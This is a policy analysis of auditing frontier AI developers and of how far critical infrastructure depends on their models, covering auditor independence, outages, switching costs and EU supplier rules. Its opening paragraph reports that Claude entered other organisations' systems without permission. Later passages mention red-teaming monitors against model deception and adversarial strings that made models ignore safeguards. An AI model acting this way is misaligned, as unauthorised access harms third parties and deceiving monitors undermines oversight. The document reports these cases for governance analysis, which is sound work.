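Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems before the reviewer examines anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' activity and found three incidents in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems without permission. The search missed some relevant records, which staff found in August while collecting material for a review by METR. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), these records revealed a fourth incident, which had happened seven months earlier. The company then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

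### Whether infrastructure auditors could do this

An experienced KRITIS auditor could check most of the security measures that protect a model's weights. But few could judge whether a test of covert abilities measures the right thing, because that requires knowing how language models learn and how their behavior misleads testers, which certification in network security doesn't teach.

Monitoring AI agents inside a company falls between AI research and security testing. It resembles the attack detection that German critical infrastructure operators already need, except that the potential attacker is a model with a legitimate account. METR's recommendation to test the monitoring by attacking it from end to end is close to a penetration test, in which hired hackers try to break in. A joint team could do this well, with AI researchers working out how a model might deceive the monitor and security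 testers checking whether the alarm sounded and whether anyone responded.

Critics doubt that there are enough qualified auditors. Anthropic has given six METR employees nearly the same internal access as its own risk assessment team, and METR can't easily provide six more for every competitor. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that OpenAI's proposed federal framework relies on a network of certified assessors that doesn't exist yet. The EU's code of practice allows for the shortage. Signatories must use independent outside evaluators for models with systemic risk unless they have searched properly and found nobody suitable.

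However, there are also few companies to audit. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States and suggests that a government team could assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry could. METR's pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), has already covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Leaving network security to ordinary auditors would also free the few specialists for work that only they can do. The shortage is a good reason to audit only a few companies at first, but not to forgo audits altogether.

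**Dependence on the client** is a harder problem. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the conflict rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has.

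METR's published conclusions are some evidence against the charge that evaluators are soft on companies. In November it again contradicted Anthropic on an important point. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk was low in July but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. But one evaluator's good behaviour doesn't resolve the problem of authority, because a company that disliked its auditor's findings could choose a gentler auditor the next year.

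German infrastructure audits have the same weakness, because the operator chooses and pays the auditor. The difference is that the BSI can reject inadequate proof and order further checks, and the operator can't cancel these powers. The best remedy for AI is therefore to let an authority appoint the auditor, or at least approve the choice, and to collect the fees through a common fund. Anthropic says it would prefer such a fund or public money in the long run. Neither exists, so it pays Accenture, one of its other evaluators, directly, according to 春夏冬. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it is also a business partner, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

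AI companies have good reasons for secrecy. An auditor's notes could help a thief find a model's weights or help a competitor train a better model. Under its new agreement with METR, Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged documents and, in most cases, the design of its models. METR may publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can demand the removal of certain kinds of information and decides what falls into those categories.

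In November, METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers can't check whether the evidence supports those conclusions.

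Khan proposes that companies confidentially file unredacted versions of their safety reports with a regulator, who could judge whether the redactions were justified. Infrastructure law already works roughly this way, since operators report defects to the BSI but not to the public. Khan argues that a yearly audit alone wouldn't solve the problem if the auditor only tests whether a company has followed its own safety framework and doesn't check what the company left out of its report.

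A confidential file would be enough for a regulator, but Cotra also wants outside scientists to be able to judge the evaluators and rival companies to learn which safeguards work. Confidentiality does little harm in network security, because the standards are public and a list of one operator's vulnerabilities would mainly help attackers. Research on model behaviour has no such standards yet, and researchers need to see the evidence to develop them. An AI audit law should therefore keep details of weights and network defences confidential, but require companies to publish the evidence about their models' behaviour unless they can convince the regulator that a particular item is dangerous or a real trade secret.

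## How far infrastructure operators depend on AI models

The supply argument depends on whether a hospital or grid operator could manage without a provider's AI model. An auditor can't determine this by checking how well the provider guards the model, and adoption figures alone aren't enough to establish it.

### The difference between use and dependence

An operator **depends** on a model if losing it would stop or degrade the essential service before a substitute is in place. Two lengths of time decide this:

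- The **buffer** is how long the operator can keep up an acceptable service without the model.
- The **switching time** is how long it needs to get a substitute working, whether that is another model, older software or its own staff.

An operator depends on a model if replacing it would take longer than the operator's buffer, which is the time it can keep its service running without the model. Suppose a hospital uses a model to write discharge letters. If doctors have time to write the letters themselves, the hospital doesn't depend on the model. But if the hospital has cut staff and the model becomes unavailable, letters may pile up, and after five days patients waiting for them may be occupying beds that others need. If a new supplier needs three weeks to connect to the patient records, the hospital depends on the model because three weeks is longer than its five-day buffer.

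A bank that uses an AI model to check card payments has almost no time to respond if the model fails, because each payment needs an answer within about a second. But the bank doesn't depend on the model if a simpler set of rules can take over automatically.

Under this definition, an outage also gives only limited evidence of how far an operator depends on a model. If a model fails for an hour and no patient is worse off, the hospital can manage without it for at least an hour, but this doesn't show what would happen if the outage lasted a month.

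How much harm a failure does also depends on what the operator uses the model for. Four steps cover most uses:

| Step | Example | If the model stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Office work | Drafting letters, summarising reports | Staff work more slowly |
| 2. Software development and security | Writing code, looking for weaknesses | Finished programs keep running, but repairs take longer |
| 3. Decision support | Forecasting demand, advising a control room | Staff decide with less information |
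| 4. Control of physical processes | Opening valves or balancing a grid without approval | The process stops or falls back on simpler controls |

Banks have few physical processes, so automatic decisions such as blocking a payment belong at step 4.

An AI system only advises if a person must approve each action. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) separates systems that can't act without approval from systems that act alone while a person watches and can intervene. Only the first kind is decision support. A system can move from advice to control without anyone deciding that it should. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, an opinion article, argues that operators grow used to a system's recommendations until the system in effect makes the decisions. The article offers no data, but the mechanism is plausible. An engineer who has approved every suggestion for two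 years may no longer be able to do the job without them, and so couldn't quickly take over if the system became unavailable.

### Specialised machine learning and language models

Much of the AI used in infrastructure does not depend on frontier AI providers. A water company may train a small program on its own sensor readings to predict when a pump will fail. That program can run on the company's own computers, so an outage at OpenAI would not affect it.

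CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine government agencies including Germany's BSI, describes where operators use predictive machine learning and language models. It uses the Purdue Model, a standard scheme that sorts an operator's equipment into levels. Sensors and motors are at level 0, the systems that supervise a whole site are at level 3, and the business networks are at levels 4 and 5. Predictive machine learning typically runs at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically run at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. This description is a year old and comes from experts rather than a count of deployments. If it still holds, losing a language model would disrupt office work long before it affected physical equipment such as pumps.

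CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, the report of a 2024 US workshop, similarly distinguishes predictive tools from generative AI. Operators had used predictive tools for years, especially to detect intruders, but generative AI was new to them. The report advised caution in using generative AI for sensitive or mission-critical tasks.

Surveys often count large language models together with other kinds of AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of British financial firms used AI, but foundation models, which include large language models, made up only 17% of their AI uses. Eurostat found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, counting speech recognition and image analysis as well as text generation.

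The choice of sample can change the result even more. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a survey from early 2025 in which 21% of financial and real estate firms had adopted AI, alongside the Bank of England's figure of 75%. Larger firms adopt AI much more often than small ones, so a survey that includes more small firms will give a lower figure. The wording of the question also matters. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) puts the share of American federal workers "using or planning to use" AI at more than 90%, which includes people who have not yet used it.

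### The evidence by sector

In December 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study based on a year of research into AI in American infrastructure. It finds that operators increasingly rely on AI for their core work and are taking on risks they don't fully understand. It describes AI as "becoming essential" to managing the grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, and compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired security problems they are still struggling with.

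Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in when it fails. This would increase dependence by both shortening the buffer and lengthening the switching time. But their claims cover AI in general, including specialised systems that frontier AI providers neither make nor run.

**Finance** has the best data. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British financial firms, have surveyed them four times. The share using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that it reached 86% in the latest survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026).

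In the survey, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, so 2% is roughly two firms.

Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms rate as most important (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). An outside supplier may be a fraud detection company with its own specialised model, so the share that comes from frontier AI providers is probably much smaller. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems well, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about security. A firm that doesn't understand a system will find it hard to estimate how long it would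 take to replace.

In **energy**, Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2024 Department of Energy report on how generative AI extends older machine learning tools to planning the grid, choosing sites, obtaining permits and supporting operations. The department's researchers warned that such models can give different answers to the same question. The owner of Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, announced in November 2024 that staff would use generative AI to search technical documents. The software runs on computers at the plant, and engineers could still search the documents by hand.

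In **telecoms**, Deutsche Telekom and Google announced an agent in early 2025 that uses Google's Gemini model to look for faults in Telekom's mobile network and help correct them. This brings a frontier model close to the operation of a German critical service. But the network ran without the agent before, and Telekom can fall back on its engineers and older monitoring tools as long as it keeps them.

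In **transport**, the German rail company Deutsche Bahn uses a specialised AI system to help dispatchers on some suburban lines decide which train should go first after a disruption. Without it, delays would probably last longer, but dispatchers would still run the trains.

Health care providers widely use language models for paperwork. The Permanente Medical Group, a large organisation of Californian doctors, reported in 2025 that 7,260 of its doctors had used AI to take notes in about 2.6 million consultations over 63 weeks. It estimated that this saved 15,791 hours, or about 22 seconds per consultation. Some doctors save far more than this average, but it suggests that most could go back to taking their own notes the same day if the AI became unavailable.

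The evidence on **water** utilities consists more of warnings than of measurements. Pendleton and colleagues point out that a failed AI model at a bank might cause an unnecessary fraud alert, while a failed AI-enabled control system at a utility could leave pipes dry. This hypothetical comparison is a good reason for care with AI in control systems, but it doesn't establish that any water company would have to stop pumping if a frontier model became unavailable. The CSET workshop found large differences in resources between operators, and a small waterworks may have no AI system and no staff who could replace one.

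The clearest example of a frontier model being used for urgent, high-stakes decisions is military. Americans for Responsible Innovation, citing press coverage that names Claude, reports that the US armed forces used AI on classified data to help with real-time targeting in Iran. NIS2 excludes defence, but the case shows that an organisation can adopt a commercial language model for decision support within a few years of the technology's invention.

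### What outages have done so far

AI services fail often, usually for one or a few hours. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, SpaceX's AI model, all failed. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the times. *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), from the outage-tracking website IsAIDownNow, covers a later failure that affected all of Anthropic's current models. The table lists both failures alongside an earlier AI outage and three failures of the networks and clouds that AI services run on.

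| Date | What failed | How long | Reported effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming interface | More than ten hours | Errors for users and business customers |
| 20 October 2025 | Amazon's cloud in Virginia | About 15 hours | Customers of Lloyds Bank couldn't reach their accounts online |
| 29 October 2025 | Microsoft's cloud | About eight hours | Alaska Airlines lost its website and online check-in |
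| 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites | About three hours for most traffic | ChatGPT, Claude and thousands of other sites |
| 3 September 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude and Grok | 34 minutes for ChatGPT's first failure, three and a half hours for some Grok services | Users, programmers and companies renting computing power |
| 23 November 2026 | All current Claude models | 1 hour 18 minutes | Chat, coding tools and the programming interface |

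The cloud failures harmed essential services that infrastructure law is meant to protect, such as bank payments. In *Outage Chaos* (November 2026), Mir listed further failures at banks, airlines and courts, and attributed them to heavy reliance on a few cloud companies.

No comparable effect is documented for AI service outages. Xinhua's account of September's triple failure names no hospital, bank or utility that had to reduce its service, and neither does the tracker's record for November. This is weak evidence that none did, since an operator has little reason to announce that its control room went without AI advice for an hour. But the cloud failures became known at once through the banks and airlines they affected. If a bank depended on a frontier model as much as on its cloud host, its customers would probably have noticed an outage by now.

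The AI failures were also short, and most organisations can manage without any one office tool for an afternoon. A longer loss would be a better test of operators' dependence. One example is June 2026, when the American government forced the withdrawal of two Anthropic models, though customers could still use Anthropic's other models.

### How many suppliers there are

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, a worldwide survey, found that 76% of financial companies used models from OpenAI, 57% from Google, 35% from Anthropic and 15% from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These shares add up to 183%, so the average company used nearly two of the four providers. At least 33% must have used both OpenAI and Google, because their shares add up to 133%.

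Having contracts with several AI providers makes it only somewhat easier for an operator to replace one of them. A bank may have a contract with Google for its office software and one with OpenAI for its customer service, without ever having tried Google's Gemini on customers' questions. If it had to replace OpenAI, the Google contract would spare it weeks of negotiation, but it would still have to adapt and test its customer service software.

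The cloud market is more concentrated than the model market. The three largest cloud providers served more than 80% of the financial companies in the Cambridge survey. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, the top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of those that firms named, while the top three model providers accounted for 44%. By 2026, three suppliers held 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships, but the 73% and 79% figures may be based on different definitions of the category, so the rise is uncertain. Two banks that use different models may still share a cloud provider, and one failure there could stop both.

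The authorities are still studying the problem. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* says that a group of officials and companies is working on concentration risks, including those from outside model providers. *Agents of Change* (2026), a report by the British trade association techUK, urges financial firms to keep investing in mapping their dependencies and planning substitutes.

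### How quickly an operator can switch

The quickest substitute is the same model from a different seller. An operator with a second contract for Claude at Amazon, Google or Microsoft can send its requests there within minutes if Anthropic's own servers fail. IsAIDownNow lists only Anthropic's own services as affected on 23 November, so the cloud companies' versions may have kept working, but the website may not track them. Switching sellers doesn't help if the maker withdraws the model or if a flaw in the model causes the trouble.

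Moving to another maker's model takes longer. Changing the address the software sends requests to is easy, but the new model may misinterpret instructions written for the old one, use the company's other programs differently or make new kinds of mistakes. Someone who uses a model to summarise reports will barely notice the change, but a grid operator that uses one to rank alarms would first have to test the replacement on past incidents and perhaps get approval to send data to a new supplier.

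In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out. Politicians set the deadline, so it is only a rough measure of how long switching would take, but it suggests that officials thought immediate replacement would disrupt military work.

Operators have to replace models regularly because makers retire old versions. Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. An operator that needs longer than that to approve a replacement could lose its old model before the new one is approved, even if the service never fails. techUK's report recommends that technology providers be more open about model changes and retirements, which would make replacements easier to plan. Operators can also use each planned replacement to practise for having to switch models unexpectedly.

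Open-weight models could be the most independent fallback, because nobody else can switch off a copy that the operator holds. But the operator must prepare the copy in advance. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, so a one-terabyte model needs two such servers just to load. A large bank can afford them, but a municipal utility would be paying for expensive machines that sit idle most of the year.

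The Diablo Canyon project suggests that smaller models, which run on a single server, are good enough for searching documents. The best open models are some months behind the closed ones, so most office users would notice little drop in quality if they lost a closed model and switched to an open one. The lag could matter more for finding software weaknesses, where each new generation has brought large gains. An open-weight model is therefore a workable substitute for large operators that have tested it on their own tasks, and for smaller operators on narrow tasks. Downloading an untested model during an outage would not help much.

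### Whether models from different makers fail together

A backup is useful only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the service it replaces. In November 2025, a Cloudflare failure made parts of both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable, although the two companies' models were running normally. An operator using one as a backup for the other could have lost access to both.

The cause of the triple failure in September 2026 is less clear. OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, while SpaceX's AI business reported an outage at its Memphis computing centre that also affected unnamed "compute partners". CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the failures were a coincidence or resulted from a shared dependency that outsiders couldn't see. Walker (2026) notes in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are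 common but it is unusual for all three services to fail at once.

Three providers would rarely all be down at once by chance. If each had 40 one-hour outages a year at random times (invented figures), all three would be down together about once in 400 years. If all the outages fell within the same 2,000 working hours, when engineers change their systems and demand is highest, it would happen about once in 20 years. One triple failure therefore suggests a common cause but doesn't prove one. A milder explanation is that users who lost one service overloaded another, but nobody has shown that this happened.

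Even when all models are running, they can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Independent random guesses among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match only a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. An operator that uses a second model to check the first therefore catches fewer errors than it might expect.

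The same attack can also work on several models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used open models to find strings of text that made those models ignore their safeguards. The same strings worked up to 84% of the time against OpenAI's models but only about 2% of the time against Claude. The models tested are long out of date, but the gap suggests that using a second maker's model gives an operator some protection against attacks, and that the amount depends on which makers the operator combines.

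### What AI needs from infrastructure

Pendleton and colleagues stress that infrastructure and AI depend on each other. AI needs data centres supplied with electricity and water, and telecoms networks to carry requests and answers. The American Security Project estimates that more than $500 billion has gone into new American AI data centres, which add to the load on these systems.

Dependence on AI is most dangerous when an operator needs AI to repair the infrastructure that the AI runs on. In the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, mobile networks failed in many places as the batteries at their masts ran down. If a grid engineer had needed a model in a distant data centre to plan the restart, the engineer might have been unable to reach it even though it was still running. Any AI tool for restoring power should therefore work on local machines with their own electricity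 supply.

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and some of the driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars had sent remote staff so many requests for confirmation that the replies came late. The cars use specialised AI rather than a chatbot, but the same delays would affect any system that needs outside help at the same time as everyone else.

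Data centres can also disturb the grid. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia made about 60 of them switch to backup power at almost the same time. The grid lost some 1,500 megawatts of demand within seconds, more than a large nuclear reactor produces, and its operators had to bring the voltage back down. *From Code to Concrete*, by Kolasky, who also worked on the Carnegie study, recommends stress tests of the infrastructure that AI runs on, so that a failure in one part doesn't spread to the rest. Such tests would also show operators which of their supposedly separate suppliers share a power line, a cloud or a network.

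### What the evidence shows at each step

Infrastructure operators widely use frontier models for office work, but there is little sign that essential services depend on them. If a model becomes unavailable, staff can take over as long as they have the time and still know the work. The number of these jobs that operators cut will be a better measure of dependence than adoption rates, which will soon be close to 100% and will no longer distinguish one operator from another.

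**Software development and security** are closer to real dependence. A 2025 survey cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation found that 51% of professional programmers used AI tools every day, and Microsoft's chief executive said AI wrote about 30% of the company's code. If a model became unavailable, programs it had already written would keep running, but security staff could be at a disadvantage within days because they would have to look for weaknesses manually while attackers still had AI. This is a reasonable inference from what the models can do, but no such case has been documented yet.

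In **decision support**, operators depend more on specialised machine learning than on frontier models. Telekom's agent and the American military's use of Claude show that frontier models are now used for this too. Neither case shows that the service would fail without the model, and the outages so far were too short to test whether it would.

**Control of physical processes** is where failure would do the most harm and where frontier models are least common. Sharma and Pursiainen consider full automation suitable for balancing electrical loads within milliseconds, because people are too slow. The operator therefore has no manual fallback and depends on the automated system. But a request to a language model in a remote data centre usually takes a second or more, which is too slow for this work. The systems that do it run on site, so a week-long outage at every frontier AI provider would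 not stop them.

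## Whether dependence is a reason to regulate the supplier

Essential services could probably carry on without today's frontier models, but operators use these models for more of their work every year. Some politicians and financial regulators therefore want to supervise the companies that supply the models as well as the operators that use them. The argument has four steps:

1. Operators of essential services depend on a few models.
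2. A failure at one provider would therefore affect many operators at once.
3. No single operator can prevent such a failure.
4. The provider should therefore have the duties of an infrastructure operator.

### How far the argument holds

Dependence on a few models is still mostly a forecast, even in banking. Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). But Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said most current uses involve limited autonomy. She added that AI agents are beginning to take on more discretion, for example in trading strategies.

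There is better evidence that failures at suppliers spread. The first annual report under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, found that outside suppliers caused a third of financial firms' IT failures (Walker, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, 2026). About one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with a supplier (EconoTimes, *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*, 2026). Neither figure separates AI companies from other suppliers, and most failures in both counts did not begin with a supplier.

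A model can also harm many firms without going offline. ECB research in November found that a shared AI technology could expose institutions to the same risks even if they used it for different tasks (EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026)). For example, one bank might use a model to score loan applications while another uses it to detect fraud. A flaw in the model could hurt both banks, and each would see only its own part of the problem.

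An operator can't prevent a failure inside OpenAI's data centre, but it can often keep its own service running by having staff, older software or a second model ready. The best reason to think this isn't enough is that fallback plans can fail together. Suppose 300 utilities all plan to switch to the same second provider, which has spare capacity for only 100 of them. Each plan looks sound by itself, but in an outage 200 of them would fail. Only an authority that sees all the plans could notice this beforehand.

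Even then, it doesn't follow that the provider should have all the duties of an infrastructure operator. In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the principle in accident law that a duty should fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. This would make the provider responsible for repairing its servers, warning customers of faults and giving notice before it retires a model, and the operator responsible for deciding what to use the model for and what to do if it stops working, because each can do those things at the lowest cost.

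### The case for leaving the duty with operators

Operators know what is at stake in their requests, but providers usually don't. The same servers may answer a request for a recipe and one from a hospital's scheduling software, and the provider may be unable to tell which is urgent. If it had to give every request the reliability a hospital needs, all its customers would pay for protection that few of them require. A hospital can instead buy guaranteed capacity for its urgent work, or avoid using a model for that work.

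Operators can also choose their suppliers. Alexander (2026) reports in *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* that risk officers and regulators see reliance on a few technology companies as a barrier to resilience. Form3, a British payments company, already runs its service across several clouds at once. This protects it if any one of them fails, even in a way that no regulator anticipated.

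Regulating the supplier could also make operators less careful. A bank might cut back its own checks because officials have already inspected the provider. Even without designation, four in five British financial firms in the Bank of England's latest survey relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances about AI security. The European and British schemes are too new to provide good evidence on whether designation makes this worse. Both schemes keep financial firms responsible for their suppliers. Huertas and Schmidt write in *ESAs publish first list of critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* that a firm may use the authorities' findings but will probably still need its own checks.

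Labeling a supplier "critical" could mislead buyers. In law, the word means many firms depend on the supplier, but a small waterworks might think it means the supplier's model is fit for critical work. Providers could profit from that confusion, so a designation scheme should forbid them to advertise their status as an endorsement. Britain's financial regulators already have such a rule.

These objections are strongest for a large operator that buys directly from the provider. A big bank can negotiate audit rights and test a second model, while a small waterworks has to accept the standard contract. Neither can plan for the loss of a model it doesn't know it uses, which can happen when a software company builds the model into another product.

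### Duties that operators already have

Article 21(2)(d) of NIS2 requires companies to manage the security of their supply chains, particularly their relationships with direct suppliers and service providers. They must consider each direct supplier's weaknesses, the quality of its products and how securely it develops them. A grid operator that buys access to Claude from Anthropic must therefore assess Anthropic. If the operator instead buys a maintenance program that uses Claude, its direct supplier is the software company, and the wording doesn't clearly require it to assess Anthropic, though a careful operator would still ask about the model.

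Article 22 covers risks that a single company can't assess well. National officials, the European Commission and ENISA can jointly examine the supply chain for a critical technology, including non-technical risks such as foreign government influence over a supplier. Companies must then take the results into account. The process is based on the EU's 2019 assessment of 5G mobile networks, after which several countries restricted equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. An assessment of frontier models could show which products rely on the same model or cloud, which few operators could find out themselves. But operators would still be the ones who have to act on the results.

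The EU AI Act also has rules for certain high-risk uses of AI in infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the Commission's draft guidelines, sets out three conditions that must all hold:

- The developer intends the AI system to be a safety component, which directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm.
- The system helps to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
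- The operator using it is a critical entity designated under the CER Directive.

The guidelines' examples show how narrow the first condition is.

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting network load |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Analysing traffic without changing the lights |
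| Water and gas | Sensing pressure in a water system | Predicting pipeline maintenance, if separate safety systems keep working |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies that threaten grid stability | Forecasting demand, or monitoring cybersecurity |

Most current uses of frontier models in infrastructure, including office work, programming and the search for software weaknesses, fall outside these rules. The test concerns physical danger rather than dependence, so a language model might not count as high-risk even if a utility dismissed its maintenance planners and relied entirely on the model to schedule repairs.

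Operators that use high-risk systems will need to have suitable safeguards, assign qualified staff to supervise the AI, report incidents and keep records, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* (2026). But in July the EU postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because standards, guidelines and some national supervisory bodies were not ready. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly or a public authority uses them. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A private grid operator could install a system in November 2027 and run it unchanged for years without these duties.

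The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them. Without this documentation, an operator would have little basis for judging whether a model suited its purpose. Requiring providers to give notice of model retirements and faults as well would help operators without regulating the providers as infrastructure operators.

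*Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure*, by Sledjeski, proposes principles for the US Congress in case it decides to regulate how infrastructure uses AI. In the paper, published by the non-profit research organisation MITRE, Sledjeski suggests adapting existing cybersecurity practices and concentrating on high-risk functions. This would protect a control room whichever model it used, but it would not reveal if hundreds of control rooms had chosen the same one.

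### Suppliers under the German draft

Germany's draft ordinance does not treat an installation as critical merely because another critical installation needs it to operate. A practical reason for this limit is the number of supply relationships officials would otherwise have to examine. If each of the expected 1,700 critical installations had 50 important suppliers, there would be 85,000, before counting the suppliers' own suppliers.

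AG KRITIS wants the law to cover the whole production chain of an essential service instead of looking at each installation separately. It considers concentrated risks, such as one company running the control technology of several critical installations, the most dangerous. It also warns that mistakes in the ordinance affect both German acts that rely on it.

The group somewhat overstates the gap. A company that runs other firms' control technology could be a managed service provider under NIS2 and, if large enough, would have to meet the general security baseline. But it would still have none of the extra duties for critical installations, such as attack detection and regular proof of compliance, and those are the duties a shared control system most needs.

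Frontier AI providers are only partly comparable to suppliers of control systems. A power station may have to shut down soon after losing its control system, whereas an engineer who loses access to a chatbot can usually keep working. The comparison would be much closer if several grid operators let the same model operate their switches. A law that doesn't cover suppliers would treat both uses of AI the same way.

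### How DORA selects critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a financial law that has applied since January 2025, lets the three EU supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities designate technology suppliers as critical. Springlex's copy of the relevant article, *Article 31 Designation of critical ICT third-party service providers* (2022), lists the criteria. The authorities consider how much damage a large failure at the supplier would do, how important its customers are, whether those customers rely on it for critical or important functions, directly or through subcontractors, and how easily they could replace it.

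The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets numerical tests for most of this. Only services that support critical or important functions count, and a supplier must pass every test in the table.

| Test | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Customers | 10% of the firms in one category, such as banks or insurers |
| Customers' assets | 10% of all assets in that category |
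| Systemically important banks | One of global importance, three of national or European importance, or one of the latter with a very high importance score |
| Other systemic firms | One exchange, clearing house or similar institution, or three firms of other kinds |
| Substitutes | For 10% of the firms in one category, no alternative has enough capacity or switching is "highly difficult" |

Officials then judge how badly the loss of the service would affect customers, how closely those customers depend on each other and whether the supplier relies on the same subcontractors as others. The supplier has six weeks to respond before officials decide. This process is slower than Germany's count of people supplied and leaves more to judgement, but it covers the substitutes and indirect dependence that the German draft omits.

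On 18 November 2025, the authorities named the first 19 critical providers, using the registers of IT contracts that financial firms must keep, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). According to Huertas and Schmidt, these include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the data company Bloomberg, the data centre company Equinix, and Deutsche Telekom. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, but Google is also a frontier AI provider, and Amazon and Microsoft sell other developers' models. Oversight of Amazon's cloud may therefore cover the Amazon servers that run Claude, but not Anthropic's decisions about how to train or change the model.

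At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist developers were likely to meet the criteria for designation in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining (Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026)). There is no timetable, but a provider can apply to be designated, and the authorities must decide within six months. A developer might apply because one official examination could answer many of the questions its bank customers would otherwise ask separately, or because designation would help it sell to them.

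### What the overseers can do

One of the three authorities becomes the provider's lead overseer. It can demand information, investigate, inspect premises and recommend improvements. If the provider withholds information, obstructs an inspection or fails to report what it has done about recommendations, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, that is about €274,000 a day, or €50 million in total. The AI Act allows a fine of six times that total for such a company.

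The provider can reject a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national authorities can require financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. This would cost a provider that sells to most large banks far more than the penalty.

Foreign companies are another difficulty. Financial firms may use a designated provider from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation. But *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control regulators will really have over American cloud companies. The same doubts would apply to an AI developer whose engineers and model weights were all in California.

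### OpenAI under the DORA criteria

In the Cambridge survey of financial companies, 76% used OpenAI's models. The survey was worldwide and not limited to critical functions, so it can't show whether OpenAI meets the criteria, but the figure can help illustrate what the criteria would require. In a hypothetical category of 2,000 European firms, the same share would mean that 1,520 use OpenAI's models.

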